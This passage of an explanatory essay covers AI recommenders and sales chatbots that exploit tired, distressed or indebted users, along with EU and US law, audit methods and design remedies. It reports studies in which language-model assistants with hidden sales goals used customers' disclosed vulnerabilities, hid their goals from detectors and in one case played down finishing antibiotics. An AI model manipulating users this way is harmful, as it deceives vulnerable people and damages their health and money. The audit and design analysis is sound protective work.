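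If Wynn-Williams is right, people at the company chose to profit from teenagers' moods, which did not require a model to learn to do so. Even if Facebook's denial is entirely true, its models could still have learned to exploit users' emotional states, because a model can predict clicks without a label such as "worthless". Neither the leaked document nor the testimony establishes what the company's advertising models had learned.

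### TikTok and the design of the feed

The European Commission has gone further and examined the design of a whole service. On 6 February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited autoplaying videos, an endless feed, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. The Commission believes that a constant supply of new videos can put users into an "autopilot mode" and lead to compulsive use.

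People designed the endless feed and automatic playback, but the recommender learns which videos to show. Those features give it more opportunities to keep someone watching. The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long children spent on the app at night.

The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their design and algorithms and to take reasonable steps against them. A platform can fail in that duty without intending harm, so TikTok's intentions are not central to this case. The Commission said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, and suggested phasing out the endless feed, adding effective breaks at night and changing the recommender.

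TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding lets a company examine the evidence and reply, but does not establish a breach. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover only if it confirms the breach in a final decision.

### The AI Act's test of effect

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

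The invented shop would meet some of these requirements more easily than others. The pressure offer leads some tired visitors to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and hiding the renewal behind a countdown could well count as deceptive. But each purchase leaves the buyer only £8 worse off, which is unlikely to be "significant" harm to one person unless it happens repeatedly. Offering someone a loan after a gambling loss would be a much stronger case.

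The word "purposefully" makes the ban harder to apply if nobody chose the technique. However, according to the Act's introductory recitals, a company need not have intended the significant harm. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also discuss systems that learn to manipulate without being told to. A system may learn this from training data with many examples of manipulation, or because manipulative answers win approval during training on human feedback. The Commission does not consider such a system exempt merely because nobody planned the manipulation. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the EU's courts make the final decision on what "purposefully" means.

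Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", with the objective or effect of distorting behaviour in a harmful way. The ban applies whether or not the system uses a manipulative technique, but its list of vulnerabilities does not include tiredness or low mood.

The guidelines accept that a social or economic situation can be temporary under Article 5(1)(b), as with unemployment or heavy debt, but they exclude conditions such as loneliness that anyone may experience. Someone whose overdraft has run out may have protection under that provision, while someone who is exhausted or grieving generally has to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and identify a manipulative or deceptive technique. A recommender that only moves an honest offer of expensive credit to the top of the page at midnight might violate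 neither provision.

### Consumer law

Consumer law is older than AI-specific law and applies more broadly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Authorities can stop such a practice without proving that the seller used AI, acted intentionally or negligently, or caused an actual loss.

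The directive gives extra protection to groups that are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Read literally, that list also leaves out passing moods, but the Commission's 2021 guidance extends vulnerability to changing circumstances. One of its examples, similar to the claims about Facebook, is a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time adverts.

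Under one of the directive's more specific rules, a court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, "of which the trader is aware". It is doubtful whether a trader is aware of a bereavement that exists only as a pattern in its model. A column labelled "distress" would make awareness easier to prove, so the rule could give companies a reason to avoid the label while keeping the features that carry the same information. The directive's general test avoids this problem because it does not require awareness.

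In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The test, which does not refer to intent, also requires that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC's ban on unfair practices can also cover small losses, whereas the AI Act requires significant harm. The FTC's 1980 policy statement accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In the invented shop, tired visitors lose a total of £180 for every 1,000 visits the shop receives. At a million visits a day, that would be £180,000 a day.

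The shop would have a serious argument that its customers could have read the terms, since rested visitors did notice the renewal clause. But the FTC's policy statement concerns sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making, and a recommender does this if it learns to show the offer mainly to people too tired to look for the clause. The FTC would still need evidence that the recommender picks out those people, and the wording of the offer alone cannot provide it.

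The EU has been preparing a more specific law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. A 2024 Commission review found that existing consumer law was only partly effective online, and estimated the cost to consumers at €7.9 billion a year or more. The Commission's work programme scheduled the act's proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, and its definition of vulnerability would determine whether someone who is merely tired gets any new protection.

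## Auditing for exploitation without asking about intent

An auditor can look for an exploitative policy without knowing what anyone at the company intended, because it is possible to observe which offers people see in different emotional states and whether they later regret accepting them. How well an auditor can check this depends on access. A company's own staff can run the model on any input, a regulator or claimant may obtain the logs, and a consumer group usually sees only what the system shows to customers.

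### Swapping the inputs

An auditor who can run the model can use an input-swap test, which changes only the emotional-state inputs and records how the output changes. The auditor takes a frozen copy of the policy and a large sample of real visits, then runs each visit through the policy twice, once marked as tired and once as rested. The product, the price and the customer's purchase history stay the same. For one visit, the distance that the offers move is

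$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid \text{tired}, z) - \pi(a \mid \text{rested}, z) \right|$$

where $\pi(a \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the policy shows offer $a$, and $z$ stands for the inputs that do not change. The auditor averages $D$ over the sample. It is 0 if the person's state makes no difference and 1 if tired and rested people never see the same offer. If the invented shop shows the pressure offer to 96% of tired visitors and 4% of rested ones, and the plain offer to the rest, $D$ is 0.92.

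A high score does not prove exploitation, because a protective system's behaviour also depends on the customer's state. For example, a rival shop that knows tired people overlook renewal clauses might show the pressure offer to 4% of tired visitors and 96% of rested ones, and its score would also be 0.92. A betting site that stops sending bonuses to people who have just lost heavily would score high too.

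To separate these cases, the auditor has to know what each offer does to tired people. Let $h(a)$ be the share of tired visits that end in a regretted purchase when the system shows offer $a$. Then

$$H = \sum_a \left[\pi(a \mid \text{tired}, z) - \pi(a \mid \text{rested}, z)\right] h(a)$$

is positive if the policy moves tired people towards the offers they regret and negative if it moves them away. If 3.6% of tired visits end in regret under the pressure offer and 0.25% under the plain one, the invented shop scores about +3.1 percentage points and its protective rival −3.1. But the model cannot supply $h$, which has to come from records of what customers did and felt afterwards.

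A low score can also mislead, because a model that relies on proxies such as the hour may not respond to a column marked "tired". The auditor therefore has to swap the proxies too. Swapping them one at a time can produce visits that could never happen, and the model's output for those means little. It is safer to take two real visits by the same customer, one at lunchtime and one after midnight, and swap all the session features together. Some models have no separate session features because their input is a sequence of thousands of past actions. For those models, the auditor would have to shift the timing of the whole history.

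Auditing a system that writes its own messages takes another step. The auditor has the system generate many messages for each version of the visit, sorts them by tactic, and compares how often each tactic appears across versions. The result depends on which tactics the auditor sorts for, so an auditor who counts only deadlines will miss a model that has switched to claiming that two items are left in stock.

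The test requires no customers, so a company can repeat it every night after retraining. However, it cannot detect whether a system makes people tired. A long-horizon learner can keep rested customers scrolling until 2 a.m. and sell to them once they are tired. Swapping their state at the time of the sale shows how the system profits from their tiredness, but not that it caused it.

### The outcome test

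Auditors can find the missing evidence about regret in the logs. Economists who study discrimination use outcome tests, which compare what happens to different groups after a decision, such as how often borrowers in each group repay. Auditors can test a recommender in a similar way by comparing regretted purchases per visit for tired and rested people, both under the live policy and in a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who get a simpler policy.

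Suppose customers in the invented shop's holdout group see only the plain offer, and customers regret 5% of plain purchases and 40% of pressure purchases. The earlier conversion rates then give the following results.

| | Live policy | Holdout | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired visits | 9% × 40% = 3.6% | 5% × 5% = 0.25% | 3.35 points |
| Rested visits | 6% × 5% = 0.3% | 6% × 5% = 0.3% | 0 |

The gap between 3.6% and 0.3% under the live policy would not be enough by itself, since tired people might regret more of what they buy in any shop. The holdout tests for that, and here it finds no such tendency. In symbols, with $R$ for regretted purchases per visit, the estimate is

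$$\left(R_{\text{live, tired}} - R_{\text{holdout, tired}}\right) - \left(R_{\text{live, rested}} - R_{\text{holdout, rested}}\right) = 3.35 - 0 = 3.35$$

By the earlier sample-size formula, the shop would need about 260 tired visits in each group to detect the difference. With 2,000 visits a day and one customer in twenty in the holdout, collecting them would take between ten and eleven days, plus the time people take to regret their purchases.

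The auditor should show the holdout only the plain offer, because a comparison with another learned policy can miss harm that both policies cause. On a site where 40% of visits come from tired people, a learner without the fatigue feature shows everyone the pressure offer. If the holdout used that learner, tired visitors would regret 3.6% of visits in both groups, while rested visitors would regret 0.3% under the live policy and 1.6% in the holdout. The test would correctly show an improvement but miss the harm to tired visitors.

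### Why the test counts visits and not purchases

Comparing the share of buyers who regret their purchase can mislead. Randomisation makes the visitors in the two groups alike, but the policy influences who buys, so the buyers may differ.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 visitors in the holdout buy, and 10 of those buyers regret it. Among another 1,000 visitors, the live policy shows a confusing page that drives away 30 careful people who would have been happy with the product, so only 20 buy and 10 regret it. The share of buyers with regrets has risen from 20% to 50%, although the number of regretted purchases is the same. Regret per visit is 1% in both groups.

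Counting regret per visit has a weakness, because any policy that sells more will usually produce more regret. The short, clear page imagined earlier sells to 9% of tired visitors. If 5% of those buyers regret the purchase, regret per tired visit rises from 0.25% to 0.45%. To allow for this, the auditor can divide the extra regret by the extra sales. For the clear page, that is 0.2 percentage points divided by 4, or 5%, the same as for ordinary purchases. For the pressure offer, it is 3.35 divided by 4, or 84%. This ratio is only a guide, because the pressure offer can also turn a good purchase into a bad one for someone who would have bought the plain version anyway.

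If a long-horizon learner tires people out, it increases the number of tired visits, and a rate per tired visit leaves out that part of the damage. In the earlier example, tampering raised the share of tired visits from a quarter to a half, but the excess per tired visit would still be 3.35 points. The auditor can include the missing damage by also counting regretted purchases per customer assigned to each group, whatever state the customer was in.

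The outcome test also doesn't show whether the extra sales came from weakened judgement. A third randomly assigned group could help answer this by getting the same price and subscription as the pressure offer, but with the renewal stated prominently and no countdown. If tired people in this group no longer buy, a greater need for the product probably didn't cause the extra sales.

### Measuring regret and keeping the records

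Refunds are the easiest sign of regret to collect, but people also return things that do not fit, and many keep a bad purchase because returning it is a nuisance. Cancellations are a better sign for subscriptions, although people do not cancel subscriptions they have forgotten. Complaints come mainly from people with the time and confidence to make them.

A survey sent a few days or weeks later can reach people who did none of these things. It should ask whether they would accept the same offer again in a normal state, knowing only what they knew at the time. Both groups should get the same question after the same delay, because asking about regret can itself cause regret.

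General satisfaction ratings are a poor way to detect exploitation, because people who do not know they were steered have no reason to complain about it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on a language model had a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

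Unvoiced regret weakens the outcome test in two ways. If only a tenth of regret reaches the records in both groups, the shop needs about 2,700 tired visits per group instead of 260, which takes more than three months to collect. If one group voices less of its regret than the other, the measured difference between them can disappear. Suppose half of the plain buyers with regrets complain, but only one in 29 of the pressure buyers with regrets does, because the others have not yet noticed the renewal. About 0.125% of tired visits would then end in a complaint in both groups.

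To run these tests, the company has to keep a record of every offer it shows. Each record needs the features exactly as the model received them, the model's version, the offers available, the probability of choosing each one and the group the customer was in. If a language model wrote the message, the company has to keep the text too. It also has to link refunds, cancellations and survey answers to the original offer. If a subscription renews after a year, the company has to keep the records for longer than that.

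The recorded probabilities are useful because they can partly replace a holdout. If $r_i$ is 1 when visit $i$ led to a regretted purchase and 0 otherwise, the average regret under some new policy is approximately

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{live}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

To estimate what would happen if everyone saw the plain offer, the auditor counts a tired visitor 25 times if they saw that offer and had a 4% chance of seeing it. But only about 400 of 10,000 tired visits would show the plain offer, with one regretted purchase expected among them, and a second would double the estimate. The method also fails for a rule such as LinUCB, which doesn't choose offers at random. These limitations justify the expense of a proper holdout, in which a randomly chosen group of visitors sees the plain offer.

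### Looking for drift in customers' behaviour

Behaviour logs might also reveal steering without any survey. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose fitting a recurrent network with only four hidden units to each person's record of choices and rewards. The network keeps a running summary of past events. If the same event keeps repeating, such as choosing one option and getting no reward, the summary settles at a value called a fixed point. The auditor flags any user whose fixed point falls outside the range found in people whom nobody has steered.

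They tested this on the same kinds of choice game and key-pressing game that Dezfouli and colleagues used. In the choice game, the fixed point after no reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11 when people faced an adversary. If these are log-odds, as the units suggest, the preference rose from 44% to 75%.

The proposal appears as an abstract on the 2026 website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, with no track or workshop named. The site also lists posters from side events, so the paper may not have passed the conference's main review. The abstract calls the method deployable, but the evidence comes from games in which the researchers knew who had faced an adversary.

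Customers' behaviour also drifts for ordinary reasons, such as a new baby or a pay rise. A threshold that only 1% of unsteered customers cross would still flag about 10,000 in every million of them. More fundamentally, a shop can exploit tired people without changing how they behave. The pressure offer relies on a weakness they already had, so their fixed points might never move. The method seems better suited to detecting user tampering.

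### Paired messages to a sales assistant

Outsiders usually don't have access to the model or the logs, but they can still run a version of the input-swap test on a chatbot by sending it two messages that differ only in one sentence about the customer.

Jiang and colleagues did this with 15 language models playing customer-service assistants for invented companies. They wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 areas, including health, travel and insurance, each with two options. For example, an airline customer could take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The researchers first gave each model no sales goal, asked for its recommendation 20 times per decision, and kept only the decisions on which it clearly preferred one option. Then they told it, in an instruction the customer never saw, to get the customer to choose the other option.

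In each pair of messages, one disclosed a vulnerability and the other its opposite. For example, the customer felt too anxious to think straight in one and calm in the other, or was very short of money in one and had no money worries in the other. Other pairs varied whether the customer knew much about the subject or had anyone to talk to. The messages produced 619,600 replies. Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the chosen option and whether at least one sentence used the customer's disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure. When two human annotators agreed with each other and the two models also agreed with each other, the models' label matched the humans' 96% of the time.

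Their measure has the same form as the outcome test, with $e$ for the share of replies that exploit the disclosure:

$$\tau = \left(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}\right) - \left(e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}}\right)$$

In the nine open models, the sales goal raised exploitation by 6.7 points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with no money worries. Both effects were clearly above zero in seven of the nine. These effects rose to 11.6 and 15.8 points when the instruction also promised the assistant 100 points for success and told it to consider the customer's wants and fears. Having nobody to ask made no difference, and customers who knew little about the subject faced slightly less exploitation than those who knew a lot.

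The effects also depended on the assistant's goal. Distress had its largest effect, 14.5 points, when the assistant was selling something more expensive or faster, and money worries had theirs, 12.7 points, when its goal was to get the customer to skip a protective step. One assistant told a customer who was short of money that the last six days of a course of antibiotics were mostly an expensive precaution.

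One model, GPT-5.4-mini, showed the opposite pattern for money, with a score of −6.7. It advised a customer with little money against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Here the model's response depended on the customer's state in a way that protected them, but exploitation can also produce a negative score. Telling a financially comfortable customer that they can easily afford the more expensive option counts as exploiting their situation, and it lowers the score by raising the figure for the control messages. An auditor therefore has to read the two figures behind the score separately before concluding that a model protects customers.

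### Detecting exploitation from a conversation

Jiang and colleagues also trained small language models to recognise exploitation, using replies from the open models. The hardest task was separating pushes that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The test set had equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The best detector reached 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% when it also read the customer's message. General-purpose models that simply answered a question about the reply averaged at most 62%.

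The same reply can be exploitative or harmless, depending on what the customer said. When the researchers swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite, the judges changed their verdict on many replies. On those replies, a detector that read only the assistant's text did no better than chance, while one that read both sides of the conversation was right 96% of the time. Auditors who collect only the assistant's replies therefore lose useful evidence.

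Detectors also made more mistakes with customers who were short of money, the group that most needed them to work. They missed 28.6% of the open models' exploitative pushes to these customers, compared with 10.4% for customers with no money worries. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sentences that comfort someone and sentences that pressure them use mostly the same words.

Accuracy fell further on vulnerabilities the detector had not been trained on. When given one exploitative push and one ordinary one, a detector trained on all four situations ranked them correctly 84% of the time. A detector trained on the same number of replies, but from only three situations, ranked them correctly 73% of the time on the fourth. None of the four was fatigue, bereavement or a recent gambling loss, so an auditor looking for those can expect accuracy closer to 73%, or lower.

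Most replies in practice are not exploitative. In a more realistic mix, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, the better detectors caught about two thirds of them, and about two thirds of the replies they flagged were exploitative. If only 1% were exploitative and the error rates stayed the same, roughly one flag in six would be correct. Such a detector can be used to choose which conversations a person should read, but a flag alone doesn't prove that a reply was exploitative.

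When the researchers told the models to conceal their goal and write like a neutral adviser, the detectors recognised exploitation about as well as before, but they could hardly tell whether the operator had set a goal. On the closed models, they correctly ranked pushes by whether they came from an operator's goal only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Two human annotators were right on 56% and 66% of a sample of 50. Training on examples of concealed goals raised the detectors' figure to 84%. An outsider may therefore have good evidence that an assistant exploited a customer but almost none about whether the company told it to.

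### When nobody gave the instruction

All of these assistants had a written sales goal. The experiment does not show a system learning to exploit anyone, and its percentages do not measure how often that happens.

The paired messages work unchanged for learned behaviour, because the auditor only needs to send them and compare the replies. The formula is harder to apply because it subtracts the result from a condition without a goal, and an outsider cannot remove what a model learned from training on sales. The company could use the model from before that training, or the version its holdout group sees, as the baseline. Without either, the auditor has only the difference between vulnerable and control customers, which may partly reflect how the model already behaved before that training.

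Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as exploitative when a sentence used what the customer had disclosed, but learned exploitation may not appear in the wording. A model trained on conversions might learn to mention a renewing plan earlier to people who write short messages late at night, without referring to their tiredness. A bandit that reorders a page writes no sentences. For these systems, the auditor has to compare the offers themselves.

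The results suggest that a sales goal can bring out this behaviour in models already capable of it. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' disclosed distress or money worries to push the option. If a company then retrains on successful sales, and such replies sell better to those customers, training can reinforce them.

### Manipulative wording is a poor guide to harm

A count of manipulative tactics in transcripts may not reliably measure harm. One reason for caution comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of information cards about public policy, investment or health supplements. Researchers instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics towards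 a hidden goal. They gave other versions only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions on public policy, though both did better than the cards on most measures. For investment and health, the version told to manipulate was more effective on one measure each. The frequency of manipulation therefore did not consistently predict its success, but this does not show that the two are unrelated.

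People were less likely to end up on the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged outsiders. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear on people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not compare the same people when tired and when rested. Still, a conversation full of ugly tactics may have harmed nobody, and a polite one may have led to a bad purchase. Both are worth investigating, since an attempt to manipulate can be wrong even if it fails, but only evidence about outcomes can show which one did harm.

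### Test accounts and donated data

To audit a shop that personalises its pages, an auditor can use paired test accounts instead of paired messages. A program gives two new accounts the same history of searches and purchases, then has one browse quickly at midday and the other slowly at 1 a.m. The auditor needs many such pairs and should randomly assign the roles within each. Other accounts should browse slowly at midday or quickly at 1 a.m., so that the auditor can separate the effect of speed from that of the hour. Prices and stock may change overnight, so the auditor also has to check whether the site changes for everyone.

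If the system shows an offer to 96% of tired visitors and 4% of rested ones, ten visits from each group would make the difference obvious. If the figures are 30% and 20%, the auditor needs about 290 visits from each group.

Automated test accounts give the auditor control, but because a program can't get tired or regret a choice, they can show only that the site responds to signs of fatigue. A site that protects tired users would also respond to those signs. The accounts imitate the auditor's idea of fatigue, which may not include the signals the model uses. If the site recognises automated visitors, it can show them something different from what it shows people.

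Real customers can fill some of these gaps by donating their data. A browser extension can record the offers they see, as Jiang and colleagues suggest for chatbots, and people can ask companies for the data held on them, as RTM did with his bookmaker. Volunteers can also report how tired or low they feel during a visit, and say a week later whether they would buy the same thing again. This gives the auditor evidence on both parts of the definition, the offer and the regret, from people with real histories.

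If 1,000 volunteers each visited the invented shop twice in a month, they would make about 500 tired visits, with 18 regretted purchases, and 1,500 rested visits, with four or five. Without a holdout, even this large a difference would not prove that the policy caused the regret. Comparing each volunteer's tired visits with their own rested ones removes differences between people, but people may regret more of their late-night purchases in every shop. Volunteers may also be more careful than other customers, particularly if the extension keeps prompting them to report how they feel.

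Consumer bodies often hold complaint transcripts, which help auditors find cases and choose what to test. The transcripts can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, because they include only people who noticed it and complained.

### Small groups and unknown states

An average can hide a policy that exploits very few people. The chatbots that learned to target 2% of users mostly passed general tests, and an outcome test can miss such targeting too. If only 2% of the shop's visits came from people in the exploited state, with the same rates of regret as before, regret over all visits would rise from 0.30% to 0.37%. Detecting that rise would take about 116,000 visits per group. An auditor who knew which visits came from people in that state would need only 260 of them, which the shop would collect from 13,000 visits in total.

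But the auditor seldom knows which subgroups to test. Testing 100 of them at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms. Testing each at 0.05% instead would prevent most of these but require about 2.4 times as many visits per subgroup.

Emotional states that nobody recorded cause a similar difficulty. Suppose the shop's model identifies tired people perfectly from how they scroll, while the auditor knows only the time of each visit. Half of late visits come from tired people, as before, so the excess regret is 1.7 points late at night and 0.6 points at other times. The auditor underestimates the harm to tired people by half but can still see that excess regret is higher late at night. Visit times would be little help in detecting harm to grieving people, whose visits may not cluster at any particular hour.

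The auditor can avoid both problems if the company cooperates. Whenever someone in the holdout visits, the system records the offer that the live policy would have made, without showing it. The auditor then takes everyone the live policy selected for the pressure offer and compares regret between those in the live group, who saw it, and those in the holdout, who did not. Any excess regret in the live group is due to the policy, even if the selected customers are 2% of visitors and nobody knows what they have in common. To find out whether the policy selected them because of a lasting trait or a passing state, the auditor can check whether it selects the same customers on every visit or only on some.

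### The cost to privacy

To compare tired people with rested ones, an auditor has to decide who is tired. Judging this from scrolling speed or messages requires the same kind of inference that made the recommender worrying, and the people being judged may not have agreed to either. The audit will be poor unless the inference is accurate, but an accurate inference also gives the company an emotional-state variable, and adding that variable can only help a well-trained recommender sell more.

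This problem is acute in the method proposed by George and colleagues. They report that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. They present this as a way to assess risk in advance, but a company could use the same estimate to choose its targets.

Some audits need no emotional labels. Auditors can compare total regret in the live group and the holdout without them, and can also compare the people whom the live policy marked for an offer. Where labels are unavoidable, they can come from volunteers who agree to report their own tiredness. An outside auditor can keep the labels out of the training data by holding them, giving the company only group totals and deleting the rest. Deletion conflicts with the need to keep records until a yearly subscription renews. To check for exploitation, a company that sells such subscriptions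 will have to keep detailed logs of its customers' behaviour for more than a year.

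## Design measures that remove the reward for exploitation

An audit can detect an exploitative policy, but if the company deletes it and keeps the reward, the next round of training will tend to bring the policy back. To prevent that, the company has to change the learner's inputs, reward or permitted actions. Each change is easy to try out in the invented shop. Before its learner could recognise tired visitors, the shop made 57.5 sales per 1,000 visits, worth £575 in total to the buyers. Afterwards, it made 67.5 sales, worth £270.

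### Removing the feature

The obvious remedy is to delete the column that marks tired visits, which works only if nothing else in the data carries the same information. Suppose half of tired visits and a tenth of rested ones come late at night. Late visits then make up a fifth of the total, and tired people account for 62.5% of them. Among late visitors, the pressure offer converts

$$0.625 \times 9\% + 0.375 \times 4\% \approx 7.1\%$$

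and the plain offer converts

$$0.625 \times 5\% + 0.375 \times 6\% \approx 5.4\%$$

A learner whose only input is the clock therefore shows the pressure offer to everyone who visits late, and the exploitation returns. Buyers' benefit rises from £270 to about £354 per 1,000 visits, so the deletion recovers just over a quarter of what they had lost. It also shifts some of the harm to rested people who shop late, whose benefit falls by £69 because they now see the pressure offer too.

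The shop could delete the time of day as well, but scrolling speed and session length could still reveal tiredness. The pressure offer does better in any group where tired people make more than a third of visits, so the shop would have to delete enough features that no combination of the rest picks out such a group. To check, it can train a separate model to predict tiredness from the remaining features, using volunteers' reports of how tired they are. A site that logs every scroll and pause would probably fail this test.

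A company will find it harder to pass the check by deleting columns if its recommender turns each user's history into an embedding, a long list of numbers that no person can read. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) notes that people often assume embeddings are private because they are unreadable. Its own experiments test whether items can be identified, but it cites earlier work in which recommender embeddings leaked users' private attributes. To infer an attribute, an attacker trains a classifier on a sample of embeddings labelled with it. Researchers have developed ways to train an attribute out of the embedding, but to remove fatigue this way, a company would generally need to know which users were tired.

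Even complete removal protects buyers only if the plain offer does better on average. It does in this shop, but it would not on a site with many more tired visitors.

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Skladany (2025) proposes a legal ban on training AI models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience, including work on loss aversion, framing and the effect of time pressure on decisions. He argues that developers can inspect a dataset before training but can't foresee every harmful reply. Companies would have to document what they left out and disclose random samples of their data. Skladany concedes that a model might learn the same human weaknesses from how people communicate, but he does not think this excuses doing nothing.

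The concession is a serious problem for a system that learns from sales. The shop's bandit was not trained on psychology texts, and everything it has learned about tired people comes from conversion rates. For a language model that writes sales messages, the ban would remove the textbooks that explain why countdown clocks work from the training data, but not the web pages that use them. Even if the ban made deadline messages much rarer at first, weekly retraining on sales would bring the tactic back within a few weeks. The ban might still limit the tactics a model can devise before it has any sales to learn from, but it might also make the model worse at warning people about manipulation.

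### Charging the learner for regret

The shop can instead leave the features alone and correct the reward. Suppose it makes £20 on each purchase the customer keeps and nothing on a refund. As in the audit, customers regret 5% of plain purchases and 40% of pressure purchases, and suppose for now that all of them get their money back. If the reward is the margin after refunds, the two offers earn the following on each tired visit:

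$$\text{plain: } 5\% \times 95\% \times £20 = £0.95 \qquad \text{pressure: } 9\% \times 60\% \times £20 = £1.08$$

The learner keeps showing tired visitors the pressure offer because it is still profitable after refunds. The offer brings four more sales per 100 tired visits, and refunds cancel only 3.35 of them.

Subtracting a further penalty from the learner's reward for each refund can reverse the result, though no money changes hands. The penalty has to be about £3.90 per refund, on top of the lost margin, before the learner selects the plain offer for tired visitors.

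Many people who regret a purchase never ask for a refund, however. Let $m$ be the margin, $d$ the share of regretted purchases that lead to refunds, $\Delta S$ the extra sales per tired visit under the pressure offer and $\Delta R$ the extra regretted purchases. The charge $c$ must satisfy

$$c > m\left(\frac{\Delta S}{d\,\Delta R} - 1\right) = £20\left(\frac{4}{3.35\,d} - 1\right)$$

If only a quarter of regretted purchases lead to refunds, the charge has to be about £75, and if only a tenth do, it has to be about £219. A £10 charge would change nothing in either case.

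No penalty per complaint will work if customers regret the bad offer more but complain about both offers equally often, because the penalty would then reduce the reward for both by the same amount. So the shop needs to measure regret well before it debates the size of the penalty.

One way to measure regret is to survey a random sample of buyers. If the shop replaces the deduction for refunds in the learner's reward with one of about £24 for every regretted purchase, the learner will choose the plain offer whatever the refund rate. An estimate of regret for each kind of offer and visit is enough, so the shop does not need to identify the individuals who regret their purchase. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 18 answers per offer would distinguish 40% regret from 5%. With 45 pressure purchases a day, a shop that asks one buyer in twenty would collect 18 answers about the pressure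 offer in eight days if everyone answered. The survey has to continue because the learner may later switch to an offer it hasn't covered.

A reward that penalises refunds creates an incentive to obstruct them. If the learner decides where the returns link appears, it can avoid the penalty by hiding the link. A manager with the same target can avoid it by making customers telephone. A large penalty also counts against products that were sold fairly, because people return shoes that don't fit. And the reward arrives late, so for a subscription that renews after a year, the learner would have to wait a year or estimate early who will object.

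### Limiting what the learner can offer

Deleting the pressure offer works better in the shop than any change to the data. The learner can then show only the plain offer, and buyers' benefit returns to £575 whatever the features and the reward. But somebody has to identify which offer to delete, and going by the sales dashboard would lead them to delete the wrong one. A ban also has to cover the mechanism, not just one version of it. If the shop forbids countdown clocks but keeps the hidden renewal, a claim that only two are left in stock may have the same effect.

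A milder rule would let the learner choose any offer but make it show the same price and terms to everyone, rested or tired. The learner then has to pick the offer with the better average, which in this shop is the plain one, so buyers again get £575. Like removing the feature, the rule fails once more than a third of visits come from tired people. If the rule also covers page layout, it stops the shop from showing tired visitors the short, clear page that raised buyers' benefit to £675. I would therefore fix the price, the renewal terms and any deadline, and leave the learner free to vary the layout.

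A cooling-off period gives people time to undo their mistakes. Suppose a purchase counts only if the customer confirms it the next day, and everyone confirms except those who regret buying. Tired visitors then complete a purchase on 5.4% of visits under the pressure offer and 4.75% under the plain one. The learner still selects the pressure offer, for the same reason that it did when refunds were deducted, but customers who regret a purchase are no longer stuck with it.

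How well a delay protects customers depends heavily on the default. If the sale goes through unless the customer cancels, a tired person who has forgotten the purchase is still bound by it. If it lapses unless the customer confirms, the shop loses some happy buyers who never get round to confirming. The delay must also last longer than the customer's state. One night may be enough for fatigue, but a bereaved person can be in much the same condition a month later. A customer who overlooked a renewal clause may confirm the purchase when rested and still be unaware of the clause.

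### Stopping the learner from changing its customers

These measures address customers who arrive tired. A long-horizon learner can also gain by making customers tired, and researchers have proposed several ways to remove that incentive.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would penalise a recommender for changing its users in ways the designer has not approved. Designers cannot list every good or bad way for a person's preferences to change, but they can name a few changes that seem harmless, called "safe shifts". The paper uses two. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender. The learner maximises

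$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\right]$$

Each term scores the items a user chooses by a different set of preferences: the user's current preferences, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that remakes its users' tastes can score well on the first term but will score badly on the others.

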